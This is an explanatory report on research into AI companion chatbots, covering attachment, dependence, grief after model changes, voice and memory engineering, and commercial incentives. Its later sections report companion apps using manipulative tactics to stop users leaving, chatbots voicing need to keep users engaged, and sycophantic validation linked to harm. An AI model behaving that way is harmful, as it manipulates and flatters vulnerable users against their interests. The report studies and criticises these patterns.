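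After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. Every Friday they also answered questions about attachment. The main one measured separation distress by how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All rows except the last show averages over the month.

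| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, at the end | +5.8 |

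In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The gap shrank partly because the warm versions became less engaging and partly because people grew to like the cold ones. A developer who compared the two in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users would prefer the warm one a month later.

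Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Yet people felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was also faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues find this combination more worrying than fading excitement alone, because good friends come to understand each other better as they grow closer.

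Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants expected to talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the last one they did not. The rise may therefore reflect a reaction to a real ending rather than a bond that grew steadily all month. Average sadness was also below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not agree that they felt sad.

Engagement, sadness at parting and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that a chatbot puts people off if it shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life. If they are right, toning down an effusive chatbot could make its users more attached to it.

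People who discussed emotional topics also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy. This gap was about three times the effect of the warm versions, and it grew during the month. The reliance questions may partly explain it. They asked whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and advice about a quarrel with a sister is easier to act on than an argument about rail policy.

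Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. The warm versions had a larger effect on how people thought about AI. They moved people 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI systems are conscious, although most participants still didn't believe this.

### Saying goodbye

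People may say in a questionnaire that they will miss a chatbot without caring enough to do anything about it, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. After the last survey, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their AI or end the study at once. Saying goodbye took extra time, and their pay was the same either way.

In all, 44% said goodbye, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left without doing so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said it after one session. Good manners probably explain some of these goodbyes, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines. But if manners were the only reason, people should have been about as likely to say goodbye after one session as after a month.

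The test is weaker evidence that warmth creates attachment. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate setting but also fairly common with the coldest version, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Many people who said goodbye to the coldest version seem to have regretted it. About 16% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

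### What people gained

The warm versions improved mood slightly more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also combined standard scales of depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness into scores for emotional and social health. They found no detectable difference between the warm and cold versions on either score (0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health).

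These results are more informative than the null results of smaller trials because their margins of error are narrow enough to make an average benefit above 0.05 SD in emotional health or 0.10 SD in social health unlikely. Warmth may still have helped some people and harmed others by similar amounts.

People who talked about emotional matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (by 0.06 SD). It's more likely that the debates did good than that confiding in the AI did harm, because people who discussed emotions ended up about the same as the single-session group, while those who debated policy ended up slightly better. Kirk and colleagues call the difference an opportunity cost, since the time spent on emotional conversations could have gone to something that helped more.

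### Wanting more while liking less

The team also examined how each person's ratings changed, to look for people who might be becoming dependent. They measured wanting by sadness at parting, and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of "dependency formation".

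This pattern was more common with the warm versions. The published odds imply that about 21 in every 100 people showed it with a cold version and about 25 in every 100 with a warm one, a difference of about 4.3 in every 100 before rounding. The team expressed this difference as the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must encounter a risk for it to affect one extra person. Dividing 1 by the difference in risk (0.043) gives about 23, so for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern.

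Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, there was one more case for every 11 people, or about 9 more per 100, than among those who debated policy with a cold one. This comparison is closer to the difference between using a companion app and using a chatbot for information.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the team counted. The classification used only the direction of each change, so a participant whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly was in the same category as someone with large changes. A man who found the task dull by the third week but felt a little sad when it ended would qualify. Participants didn't have to be unable to stop, and their lives didn't have to have suffered. The pattern also appeared in about a fifth of the people who talked to cold, formal versions of the chatbot, so warmth cannot explain most of the cases.

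### Which comparisons were random

The team used random assignment to compare warm and cold versions, emotional and political topics, and chatbots with and without memory. It did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-session studies, so comparisons between the two studies are less reliable. The higher rate of goodbyes after a month and the apparent benefit of policy debates both depend on such comparisons.

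The trial also cannot show that sadness at parting leads people to seek more AI company. Participants who felt sadder were more likely to say they would seek it, but people who enjoy talking to AI would probably report both the sadness and the intention. Participants reported only what they intended to do. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, few people were still using Replika four weeks after the study ended, so such intentions may not last.

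Kirk and colleagues had twice as many participants as Fang and colleagues and measured milder signs of attachment, which may explain why they detected effects that Fang's team did not. Neither team studied people who had sought out a companion chatbot themselves, many of whom have used one for months or years.

### Whether users form attachments

Attachment theory could explain why people might become dependent on a companion they chose. Psychologists developed it to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adults. According to the theory, stress triggers an inborn drive to seek out someone who provides safety. De Freitas argues that relationships with AI companions are attachments in this sense, because users show the theory's four established markers.

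People try to stay close to someone they are attached to. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, for between a few minutes and several hours. Some kept it open while they worked. People also become distressed when separated from the person they are attached to, turn to that person as a "safe haven" when upset, and use them as a "secure base", a source of confidence that lets them explore and act independently. A child uses her father as a secure base when having him nearby gives her the confidence to run off and play.

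De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects. People also form bonds with celebrities, pets and treasured belongings, but De Freitas argues that AI companions combine features that these have only in part. An AI companion answers and appears to understand, as a friend can, but it also never seems to judge and is available at any hour.

The evidence for the four markers is uneven. Experiments on momentary relief support the idea of a safe haven, but watching YouTube also provides some comfort, so comfort alone would not distinguish an attachment from a pleasant distraction. De Freitas acknowledges that the case for a secure base is the most tentative. It depends partly on the trial of Flourish, whose benefits may have come from the time the app encouraged students to spend with other people.

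Some researchers apply a stricter test, described in *Human-AI attachment*. They consider a person attached to an AI only if the person seeks it out when upset, is significantly distressed by separation and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. By that standard, the mild sadness in the British trial would not count as attachment for most participants. Long-term Replika users are more likely to meet it, and changes to the app have shown how some of them react to losing the chatbot.

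### When a companion changes

In February 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which some found less warm and less familiar. De Freitas and three colleagues used the two events as natural experiments in *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026). According to Lakhan, they analysed 54,861 online posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants.

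After both changes, Reddit users expressed more sadness and longing for the old version, and showed more signs of poor mental health. Some described losing a friend or partner. Replika users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT users, and in both groups the reaction was strongest among people who had described the chatbot as someone they were attached to. ChatGPT users may have reacted less partly because many had lost a useful tool rather than a companion.

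To distinguish grief from ordinary customer disappointment, the team asked Replika users to predict how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their companion as to lose other favourite products, such as an app, a game character or a car, but they expected to mourn the companion more. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more than the companion. This suggests that at least some of the distress is grief. However, predictions about grief can be wrong, and people who post on a Replika forum are probably fonder of the app than most users are.

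Grief does not show that someone was emotionally dependent. If a widow cries for weeks but still goes to work, eats and sees her daughter, most people would not call her grief a disorder. Lakhan makes the same point about AI companions and proposes judging dependence by flexibility instead. On this view, the concern is someone who repeatedly can't pause or adapt, even when the relationship interferes with sleep or with things they care about. Lakhan offers this as a hypothesis, and it may predict no more than existing measures of dependence.

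Product changes can also distort research on the effects of companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 active Replika users on Reddit and compared what they wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who discussed Alexa or Google Assistant and people who discussed neither. After their first Replika post, the users wrote more about other people, but their language also showed more grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

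The researchers found these users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play. Some of the later grief and loneliness may therefore come from losing a companion rather than from having one. People may also first post in such a forum when their lives, or their relationships with the app, are going badly. Comparing them with Alexa users doesn't remove this problem, because few people turn to a forum about a voice assistant when their lives are going badly.

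### Caring for a chatbot

Users may find a companion chatbot hard to leave because they want to care for it, as well as because it comforts them. Attachment theorists describe a drive to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed, and De Freitas argues that a chatbot that expresses loneliness or need can also trigger this drive. A user who closes the app then gives up a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone. Some companion apps send messages expressing such needs just as the user tries to leave.

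This account fits the Replika users who regularly check how their companion is feeling. It also suggests another way AI could displace contact with people, by using up attention that a user would have given to others. A retired woman who spends an hour every evening cheering up her chatbot may have less energy to ring a friend who is ill. If Lott and Hasselberger are right that chatbots have no interests, her effort helps nobody.

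De Freitas thinks two groups may be especially vulnerable. Older people who have lost family or pets may have few others to care for, and adolescents are sensitive to social demands but have weaker control over their impulses. Researchers can test the theory. If it is right, a companion's displays of need should keep people engaged longer when they are already attached to it. People who feel responsible for a companion should also see other people less often than users who get just as much comfort from one but don't feel responsible for it.

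Pets and Tamagotchis also arouse the drive to care. But a dog whines because it is hungry, while a company can decide when a chatbot appears to need someone. The company can also remove that behaviour without taking away the comfort the chatbot provides, as De Freitas recommends. This makes it useful to distinguish the drive to care from the drive to seek comfort, even if researchers disagree about calling these bonds attachments.

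### Whether "addiction" is the right word

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists as a distinct problem. It argues there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or become less able to function. Without such evidence, a questionnaire adapted from research on gambling or smartphones may only identify people who use a chatbot often and like it. Researchers could use the same method to find an apparent addiction to almost any hobby.

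Loose definitions add to the problem, because studies that use the same word may be about different people. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes one paper that defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. By that definition, a student who can't stop asking ChatGPT to write his essays, but feels nothing for it, is not addicted. Yet *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* uses "dependence" for cases like his, in which people hand AI the thinking they could do themselves.

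The evidence is also thin. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) examined 51 publications on engagement with and dependence on conversational AI. Only 22 reported first-hand data, of which Yan rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep full records of the search, so another reviewer might have chosen and rated the studies differently.

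Some users describe something that resembles addiction. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* summarises an analysis of 334 Reddit posts whose writers said or feared they were addicted to chatbots. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or found that their work or studies suffered. Some treated the chatbot as a friend or partner, while others were absorbed in role-play or kept asking it for information, so not all of them wanted company.

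Those posts are evidence that some users lose control, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected people who already thought they might be addicted. The sceptics have a stronger case against calling users in general addicted than against using the word for someone who has tried several times to quit and failed.

### How many people are affected

In October 2025, Platformer reported, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. DIGIT also reports that 0.03% of messages showed such signs.

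By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them would have shown these signs each week. But the share could easily have changed, because OpenAI has replaced its models and tried to discourage such reliance. It now also tests whether a model's replies break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence, but these tests measure the chatbot's behavior, not how users feel.

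The percentage looks small partly because most people use ChatGPT for things other than company. If one in twenty weekly users talked to it for company, and all the attached users were among them, 0.15% of all users would be 3% of that group. The share over a year would also be higher than in any one week, unless the same people showed the signs every week.

OpenAI's estimate is based on conversations, which seriously limits how well it can measure dependence. People show that they need a chatbot by how they feel when they cannot use it, and they are not sending it messages then. A dependent user may also never mention their dependence, while someone who writes "I love you" to ChatGPT after it fixes a spreadsheet may not be attached at all.

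The most severe cases have reached the courts. The OECD's AI incident database entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes lawsuits that link GPT-4o's excessive validation of users to serious harm, including suicides, and connects these harms to OpenAI's decision to retire the model. Psychiatrists have also reported cases involving false beliefs and psychotic symptoms. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that intensive use may reinforce such beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, contribute to such symptoms.

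Such cases can reveal how harm might happen. Conversation records may show that a chatbot encouraged someone's despair or discouraged them from telling their family, and a company can act on that without waiting for statistics. But the cases cannot show how common the harm is, because most people who are harmed never sue, and some who sue may have been in danger whatever the chatbot said. Among 900 million people, tens of thousands would die by suicide in an ordinary year even if ChatGPT did not exist. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower that number, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users.

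OpenAI could get a better estimate of ordinary dependence by asking a random sample of users how they felt during one of its outages, what they missed and whether another chatbot would have done just as well. Most would probably report only inconvenience. People who could not sleep because one particular companion was gone would be much closer to what researchers mean by emotional dependence, and the sample would show how common they are.

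## What engineering could add to make chatbots more like human company

Most of the trials tested chatbots that communicated by text and waited for the user to begin. Newer systems can do more, so a better companion might succeed where Sam and Replika did not, depending on why the earlier chatbots fell short. Developers can train a voice model to interrupt less, but they can't easily make it give up something, such as a free evening, to spend time with the user.

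### Speech and turn-taking

A friend on the phone can hear that someone is close to tears, but a text message may not reveal it. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist whom Osmonbekov quotes, says people form weaker ties by typing than face to face, and that these ties bring fewer positive emotions. If the same applies to machines, a good voice should make a chatbot better company.

The first version of ChatGPT Voice used three models in a row. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), this chain was slow and could lose information. The next version handled sound within a single model but still relied on silence to judge when the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a system cuts the user off if it makes this judgment too soon and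 seems sluggish if it makes it too late. A widow who stops mid-sentence while describing her husband's last week is likely to be cut off.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time ("full-duplex", in engineering terms). It chooses many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, and it passes hard questions to a stronger model while keeping the conversation going.

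*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models, though not GPT-Live, on 4,691 moments from real and synthetic conversations. The table gives the range for the four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba.

| What the model had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Stop talking when the user interrupts | 100% |
| Stay silent while the user still has the floor | 89–100% |
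| Resume after an interruption | 78–97% |
| Begin a reply at the right time | 28–41% |
| Interrupt when the situation calls for it | 0–9% |
| Give a brief signal such as "mm-hm" | 0–4% |

The commercial models gave way politely but had poor timing. Across all the models, replies were on time in 61% of cases that called for a delay but only 8% of those that called for an immediate answer. When a listener's reaction called for a shorter or simpler explanation, the models usually kept talking, as they should have, but shortened or simplified it only about 5% of the time.

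Casual conversation seems especially hard. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 turn-taking systems and found that they falsely detected interruptions most often in casual talk, where listeners make many small noises of agreement.

These problems will probably shrink, but there is little evidence that a better voice reduces loneliness. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode after conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Such short comparisons can mislead. In the British trial, the early advantage of warm chatbots had mostly disappeared by the twentieth session. Fang and colleagues found that voice had no significant effect on loneliness over four weeks, but they tested an older voice, so a trial of GPT-Live could turn out differently. OpenAI is monitoring whether users come to rely emotionally on GPT-Live.

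### A memory of a shared past

Memory can make separate chats feel like one relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, found that memory affected whether the teenagers experienced a companion as the same one over time.

A language model does not normally learn from its conversations with a user. Developers instead store old messages, or notes about them, outside the model. When the user sends a new message, the software searches for relevant records and gives them to the model along with the message. This search can miss the right record even when everything the user has told the chatbot is stored.

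*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied memory using 27,218 messages between ten people and their AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something from an earlier conversation, and the relevant message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A system that looked only at the most recent messages found what it needed 95.9% of the time overall, but only 2.2% of the time when the answer lay far back. A developer who checked only the overall figure would miss that the system usually failed when an old friend would have remembered.

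The systems were also barely better than chance at recognising when the past mattered. Labelling the same old messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages" made models bring up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when there was no need. Two of the ten people supplied nearly three-quarters of the messages, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users about how it felt when chatbots remembered things well or badly. One woman liked it when her chatbot asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" But when she was happily singing karaoke, it asked if she was okay because she had been low two days before. Another user wanted an iced drink on a hot day, but the chatbot kept bringing up an old preference for avoiding cold drinks.

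Guo and colleagues instructed models to check, before using a memory, whether it is still true, whether the user would permit its use and whether it adds anything now. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but the advantage was clear for only three of the five models tested, and no users judged the replies.

The British trial is the best test of whether memory makes a chatbot better company. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot with access to past conversations. Those participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the chatbot without access, and saw it as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points). But they found it no more engaging or likeable, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of the other participants.

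This result may be partly because few messages depend on earlier conversations. In twenty short conversations, a chatbot has few chances to remember anything that matters. If a companion asked a father about his daughter's operation on the right morning, it might mean a great deal to him, but the effect might not show up in a monthly average.

### Contacting the user first

A language model normally runs only when somebody sends it a message. Developers can let it write first by adding a program that prompts it at intervals to decide whether to send a message. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes one such system. In one example, the AI reads a message, doesn't reply, and reconsiders 20 minutes later. In another, it starts a new conversation after both sides have said goodbye.

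Programming a chatbot to message first is easy compared with judging when a message would be welcome. "How did the interview go?" is kind at the right time, but a chatbot that can send it can also pester people. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) found that companions ended each turn with another question, which coaxed people to stay. One companion told a user who was leaving for school to come back that night and report how the day had gone. One of the daily users Guo and colleagues interviewed had turned off unprompted messages.

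In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), users gave high ratings for emotional engagement and empathy to an agent that took the initiative. These ratings don't show whether unprompted messages make anyone less lonely. A company could test this by giving all users the same companion but letting it start conversations with only a random half of them.

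Even a well-timed message from a chatbot may mean less than one from a friend. The friend thought of this person despite having other things to think about, while the chatbot wrote because a program triggered it.

### Honest disagreement

Developers can make a chatbot less agreeable by instructing it to question what users say, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. It is much harder to make it disagree when it should, because a chatbot is usually told only one side of a quarrel, while a friend may know both people and remember their earlier quarrels.

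Training also tends to reward agreement. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on the replies people prefer in single interactions, which may explain why the models are so sociable and sycophantic. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) notes that users feel that companion chatbots don't make the demands people make on each other. A companion that argued would make some of those demands, and some users would stop using it.

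People who talked to a neutral AI for three weeks were more satisfied with their social lives than people who talked to a sycophantic one. This suggests constant agreement does harm, but not that a chatbot's disagreement can replace a friend's. A friend who tells a man he is drinking too much risks an argument and perhaps the friendship, so he can infer that she is worried about him. A chatbot that says the same thing risks at most a cancelled subscription, and the company bears that loss.

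### Staying the same character

A companion chatbot's character comes from a written description, its stored memories and the underlying model. A company can carry the description and memories over to a new model, but the new model may respond differently to them. A character described as "dry, affectionate" might come across as sarcastic, for example. Keeping the old model available avoids the problem for as long as the company is willing to run it.

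Companions can be inconsistent even without an update. Behnam and colleagues cite ANCHOR, a test of whether companions stay consistent across 2,008 conversations with 27 characters. With each of the three kinds of memory tested, the companions' recall of the user's state of mind was close to chance.

The grief that followed changes to Replika and ChatGPT shows that some users value a stable character, but not that stability makes them less lonely, because losing something can hurt even if having it did little good. A company could learn more by delaying an update for a random half of its users and comparing how lonely the two groups are.

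A chatbot companion may change overnight because its maker replaced the software. People change too, but a man whose friend becomes short-tempered after losing her job can understand the change and help her through it.

### A body and touch

*If I Can See You* (2026) cites research in which gaze, gesture and other physical features of robots and animated characters affected how warm and caring they seemed. Whether giving a chatbot a body makes people less lonely is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from older people.

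*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies that measured loneliness. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in the four studies of robots and by 0.27 in the six studies of chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters. The true figure for robots could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.94, so robots may not reduce loneliness any more than the others do.

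These figures also compare the same people before and after, without a control group. People who join a study when they are unusually lonely often become less lonely anyway. *Wired for companionship* found a larger fall of 0.59 SD across 19 studies of social robots, but the same doubt applies because it mixed studies with and without control groups. None of the studies that Satake and colleagues combined used a large language model, so their results provide little evidence about how well a modern chatbot would work in a robot's body.

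*Digital bridges to social connection* compared robots against no treatment. In two studies, a robotic cat or seal reduced loneliness among older people in long-term care by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect. In two others, robots that could converse reduced it by 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If this difference is real, a robot that people can hold and stroke may help more than one they can talk to.

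Two studies of each kind are too few to establish that. One of the studies of conversational robots involved younger people with mental health difficulties, whose needs may differ from those of care home residents. A robotic seal may also give residents and staff something to talk about with each other.

Results for newer robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot improved more on loneliness and isolation than those without one. In another study of a robot called Hyodol, loneliness fell in some groups of users, but the drop was not statistically significant. People in London and Osaka liked the idea of a companion robot that used a language model but worried about slow replies and awkward turn-taking, which also affect voice models.

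### Whether more human-like means more satisfying

These results give little support to the idea that each human-like feature makes a chatbot more satisfying. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderate relationship-seeking best. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3 in their trial, a little below the +0.5 that people liked most. If the trend continues, models could soon exceed that level and become less appealing.

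The main exception is that warmer chatbots gave people more momentary relief in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. But no trial has shown that giving a chatbot a voice or memory brings lasting relief.

Researchers have tested these features mostly one at a time, so a system that combined them well might achieve what no single feature has. Remembering the anniversary of a death is of little use if the companion never brings it up, and bringing it up may do harm if the companion then talks over the reply. However, the trial in which students texted each other suggests that much of this engineering is unnecessary. The students met briefly in person and then communicated by text, and they wrote less empathically than the chatbot did.

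### What depends on the partner

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by someone because "there's nothing there". Most of the users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also thought that the main things AI empathy lacked were shared feeling and real concern for another person.

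Slow replies and forgotten names are engineering problems. But Perry argues that a friend's company is meaningful partly because she has limited time, could have spent it with someone else, and has something to lose. Improving a chatbot's conversation does not make any of these things true of it.

Spending time with a user would be a sacrifice for an AI companion only if it had aims of its own that the conversation delayed. It would also have to be unable to run copies of itself, since otherwise it could spend the same evening with a million other people. A company could restrict each companion to two hours a day, but if the companion had nothing else to do, only the user would lose anything.

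An AI's choice to keep someone company would mean something only if the AI could refuse a user or leave, and if its choice depended on what that particular person was like. Suppose a company built AI companions that each accepted one applicant in ten. If they picked the people most likely to keep paying, being chosen would show only that someone was likely to be a good customer.

An AI would have something at stake in a friendship only if it could be better or worse off and the friendship affected how well off it was. Lott and Hasselberger argue that no existing chatbot meets this condition. If a future one did, users could really help it, but they could also hurt it by deleting the app. Its developer would have created something that people owed consideration, and could no longer treat it simply as a product.

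It is far easier to make an AI only appear to meet these conditions. A program can wait an hour before replying, as if it had been busy, or claim to have turned somebody else down. *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (Juan, Wang and Lee, 2026) proposes judging AI empathy by signs of effort such as emotional richness, taking the other person's perspective and fitting the reply to the context. These qualities in a handwritten letter suggest the writer made an effort, but a language model can produce them in seconds for anyone.

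In the British trial, some participants used a chatbot that had no access to past conversations. Those given a warm version rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than those given a cold version. If people can mistake warmth for memory, they could probably mistake it for commitment too, so asking users whether their companion cares about them would not show whether an AI met these conditions.

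### Helping users reach other people

Developers could instead build systems that help people find and keep human company. Zhao and colleagues urge designers to consider how assistants affect opportunities for connection and collaboration, not only how well they complete tasks. An assistant helping a woman plan her garden could mention that a neighbour whose roses she admires might know what grows in the local soil.

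Some systems act as go-betweens. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) is about a chatbot that helps couples disclose things to each other. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which lonely people aged 65 or over, living alone in and around Tokyo, had a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and let them talk with human operators or their families. If such a robot makes people less lonely, much of the effect may come from the people they talk to through it.

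The trial of Flourish, the app that recommends social activities, comes closest to testing whether a chatbot can get people to spend more time with each other. But the app also suggested solitary activities, so its small benefit may not have come from the social ones. A clearer test would compare two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they suggest seeing people or doing things alone. Researchers would measure users' loneliness and contact with people several months later.

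A chatbot that suggests contacting other people helps only users who have someone to contact. Telling an 85-year-old who has outlived her friends to ring a friend would be useless and perhaps cruel. She needs a system that connects her to a person, but paying people to answer would remove much of the cost advantage of chatbots.

Pairing lonely people with each other avoids some of the cost of paid listeners. The student trial that the University of British Columbia describes needed none, because the students kept each other company. Software could arrange similar pairs on a much larger scale, though it would have to screen out people who meant harm and find new partners for those whose first match failed. Each person would also be of use to someone else, which a chatbot cannot offer.

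## Why companies would or would not sell human-like companions

Most companies that sell companionship earn more when users stay, and a company that helps a lonely user find friends may lose that customer. But some companies have reasons to hold back from selling human-like companions, including lawsuits, new laws and the fact that most people use the large assistants for practical tasks.

### How companionship earns money

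Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that all three bring in more from users who stay engaged. It also notes that the apps have long sessions but lose many customers over time, which gives companies a strong reason to try to keep them.

A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people talk to its companion. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same fee whether someone talks for ten minutes a day or five hours, and it has to pay for the computing behind every reply. Its most profitable subscribers are therefore fond enough of the companion to renew but don't talk to it for hours every day.

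The companion market is still small. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that companion apps were on course to earn $120 million that year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The comparison understates the demand for company, because when someone pays for ChatGPT and talks to it about a divorce, the money is counted as OpenAI's revenue rather than as companion-app revenue.

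Some large companies have moved toward selling human-like companions and others away from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. He suggested that AI could fill some of the gap but probably would not replace meeting in person. Meta lets users create AI characters on its social networks, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see. In the British trial, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot at 68 out of 100 on average, so an advertiser could learn a good deal from such conversations.

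In July 2025 xAI added companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character who became more intimate as users built up her affection. Character.AI, by contrast, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025.

OpenAI's record is mixed. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had passed up some ways of growing faster, such as offering a "sexbot avatar". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, a plan OpenAI then delayed. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 but promised not to optimise for the time people spend using it.

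### Training for the first impression

A company can end up with a human-like chatbot without deciding to sell companionship. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give replies that the second model scores highly.

If raters choose the warmer of two equally useful replies 55% of the time, a chatbot that learned to maximise the predicted score would be warm in nearly all its replies, because the warmer reply would have the higher predicted score each time. Developers reduce this effect by limiting how far training can move a model, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the chatbot. The raters also don't come back a month later, and in the British trial most of the warm versions' early advantage had gone by then.

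This may help explain the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues found in models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, then used GPT-4.1 to score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of 0.26 points.

This is good evidence that models became more sociable over those years, but weaker evidence of why. Either training on short-term preferences or a deliberate decision to make chatbots friendlier would produce the trend. The team built the prompt set to test for relationship-seeking, so the scores don't show how a model behaves when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula. The survey also ends in 2025, before the newest models.

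Kirk and colleagues mention that companies could let users choose between a friendly tone and a more professional one, instead of selling a single level of warmth. Several large providers already do this. Offering the choice respects people's preferences, but the people who choose the warmest setting may be those most likely to become attached.

### What companion apps say when users leave

The clearest evidence that companion apps discourage users from leaving comes from an audit by De Freitas and colleagues. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, for example with "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies.

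Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. No replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used any, although De Freitas has a financial interest in it. The wide range suggests that a company has considerable control over this behaviour.

It is less certain that anyone planned the chatbots' objections to goodbyes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team talked to popular characters, and a possessive character might object to a goodbye because it was written to act that way. But a company that profits from such replies has little reason to remove them, whoever wrote the character.

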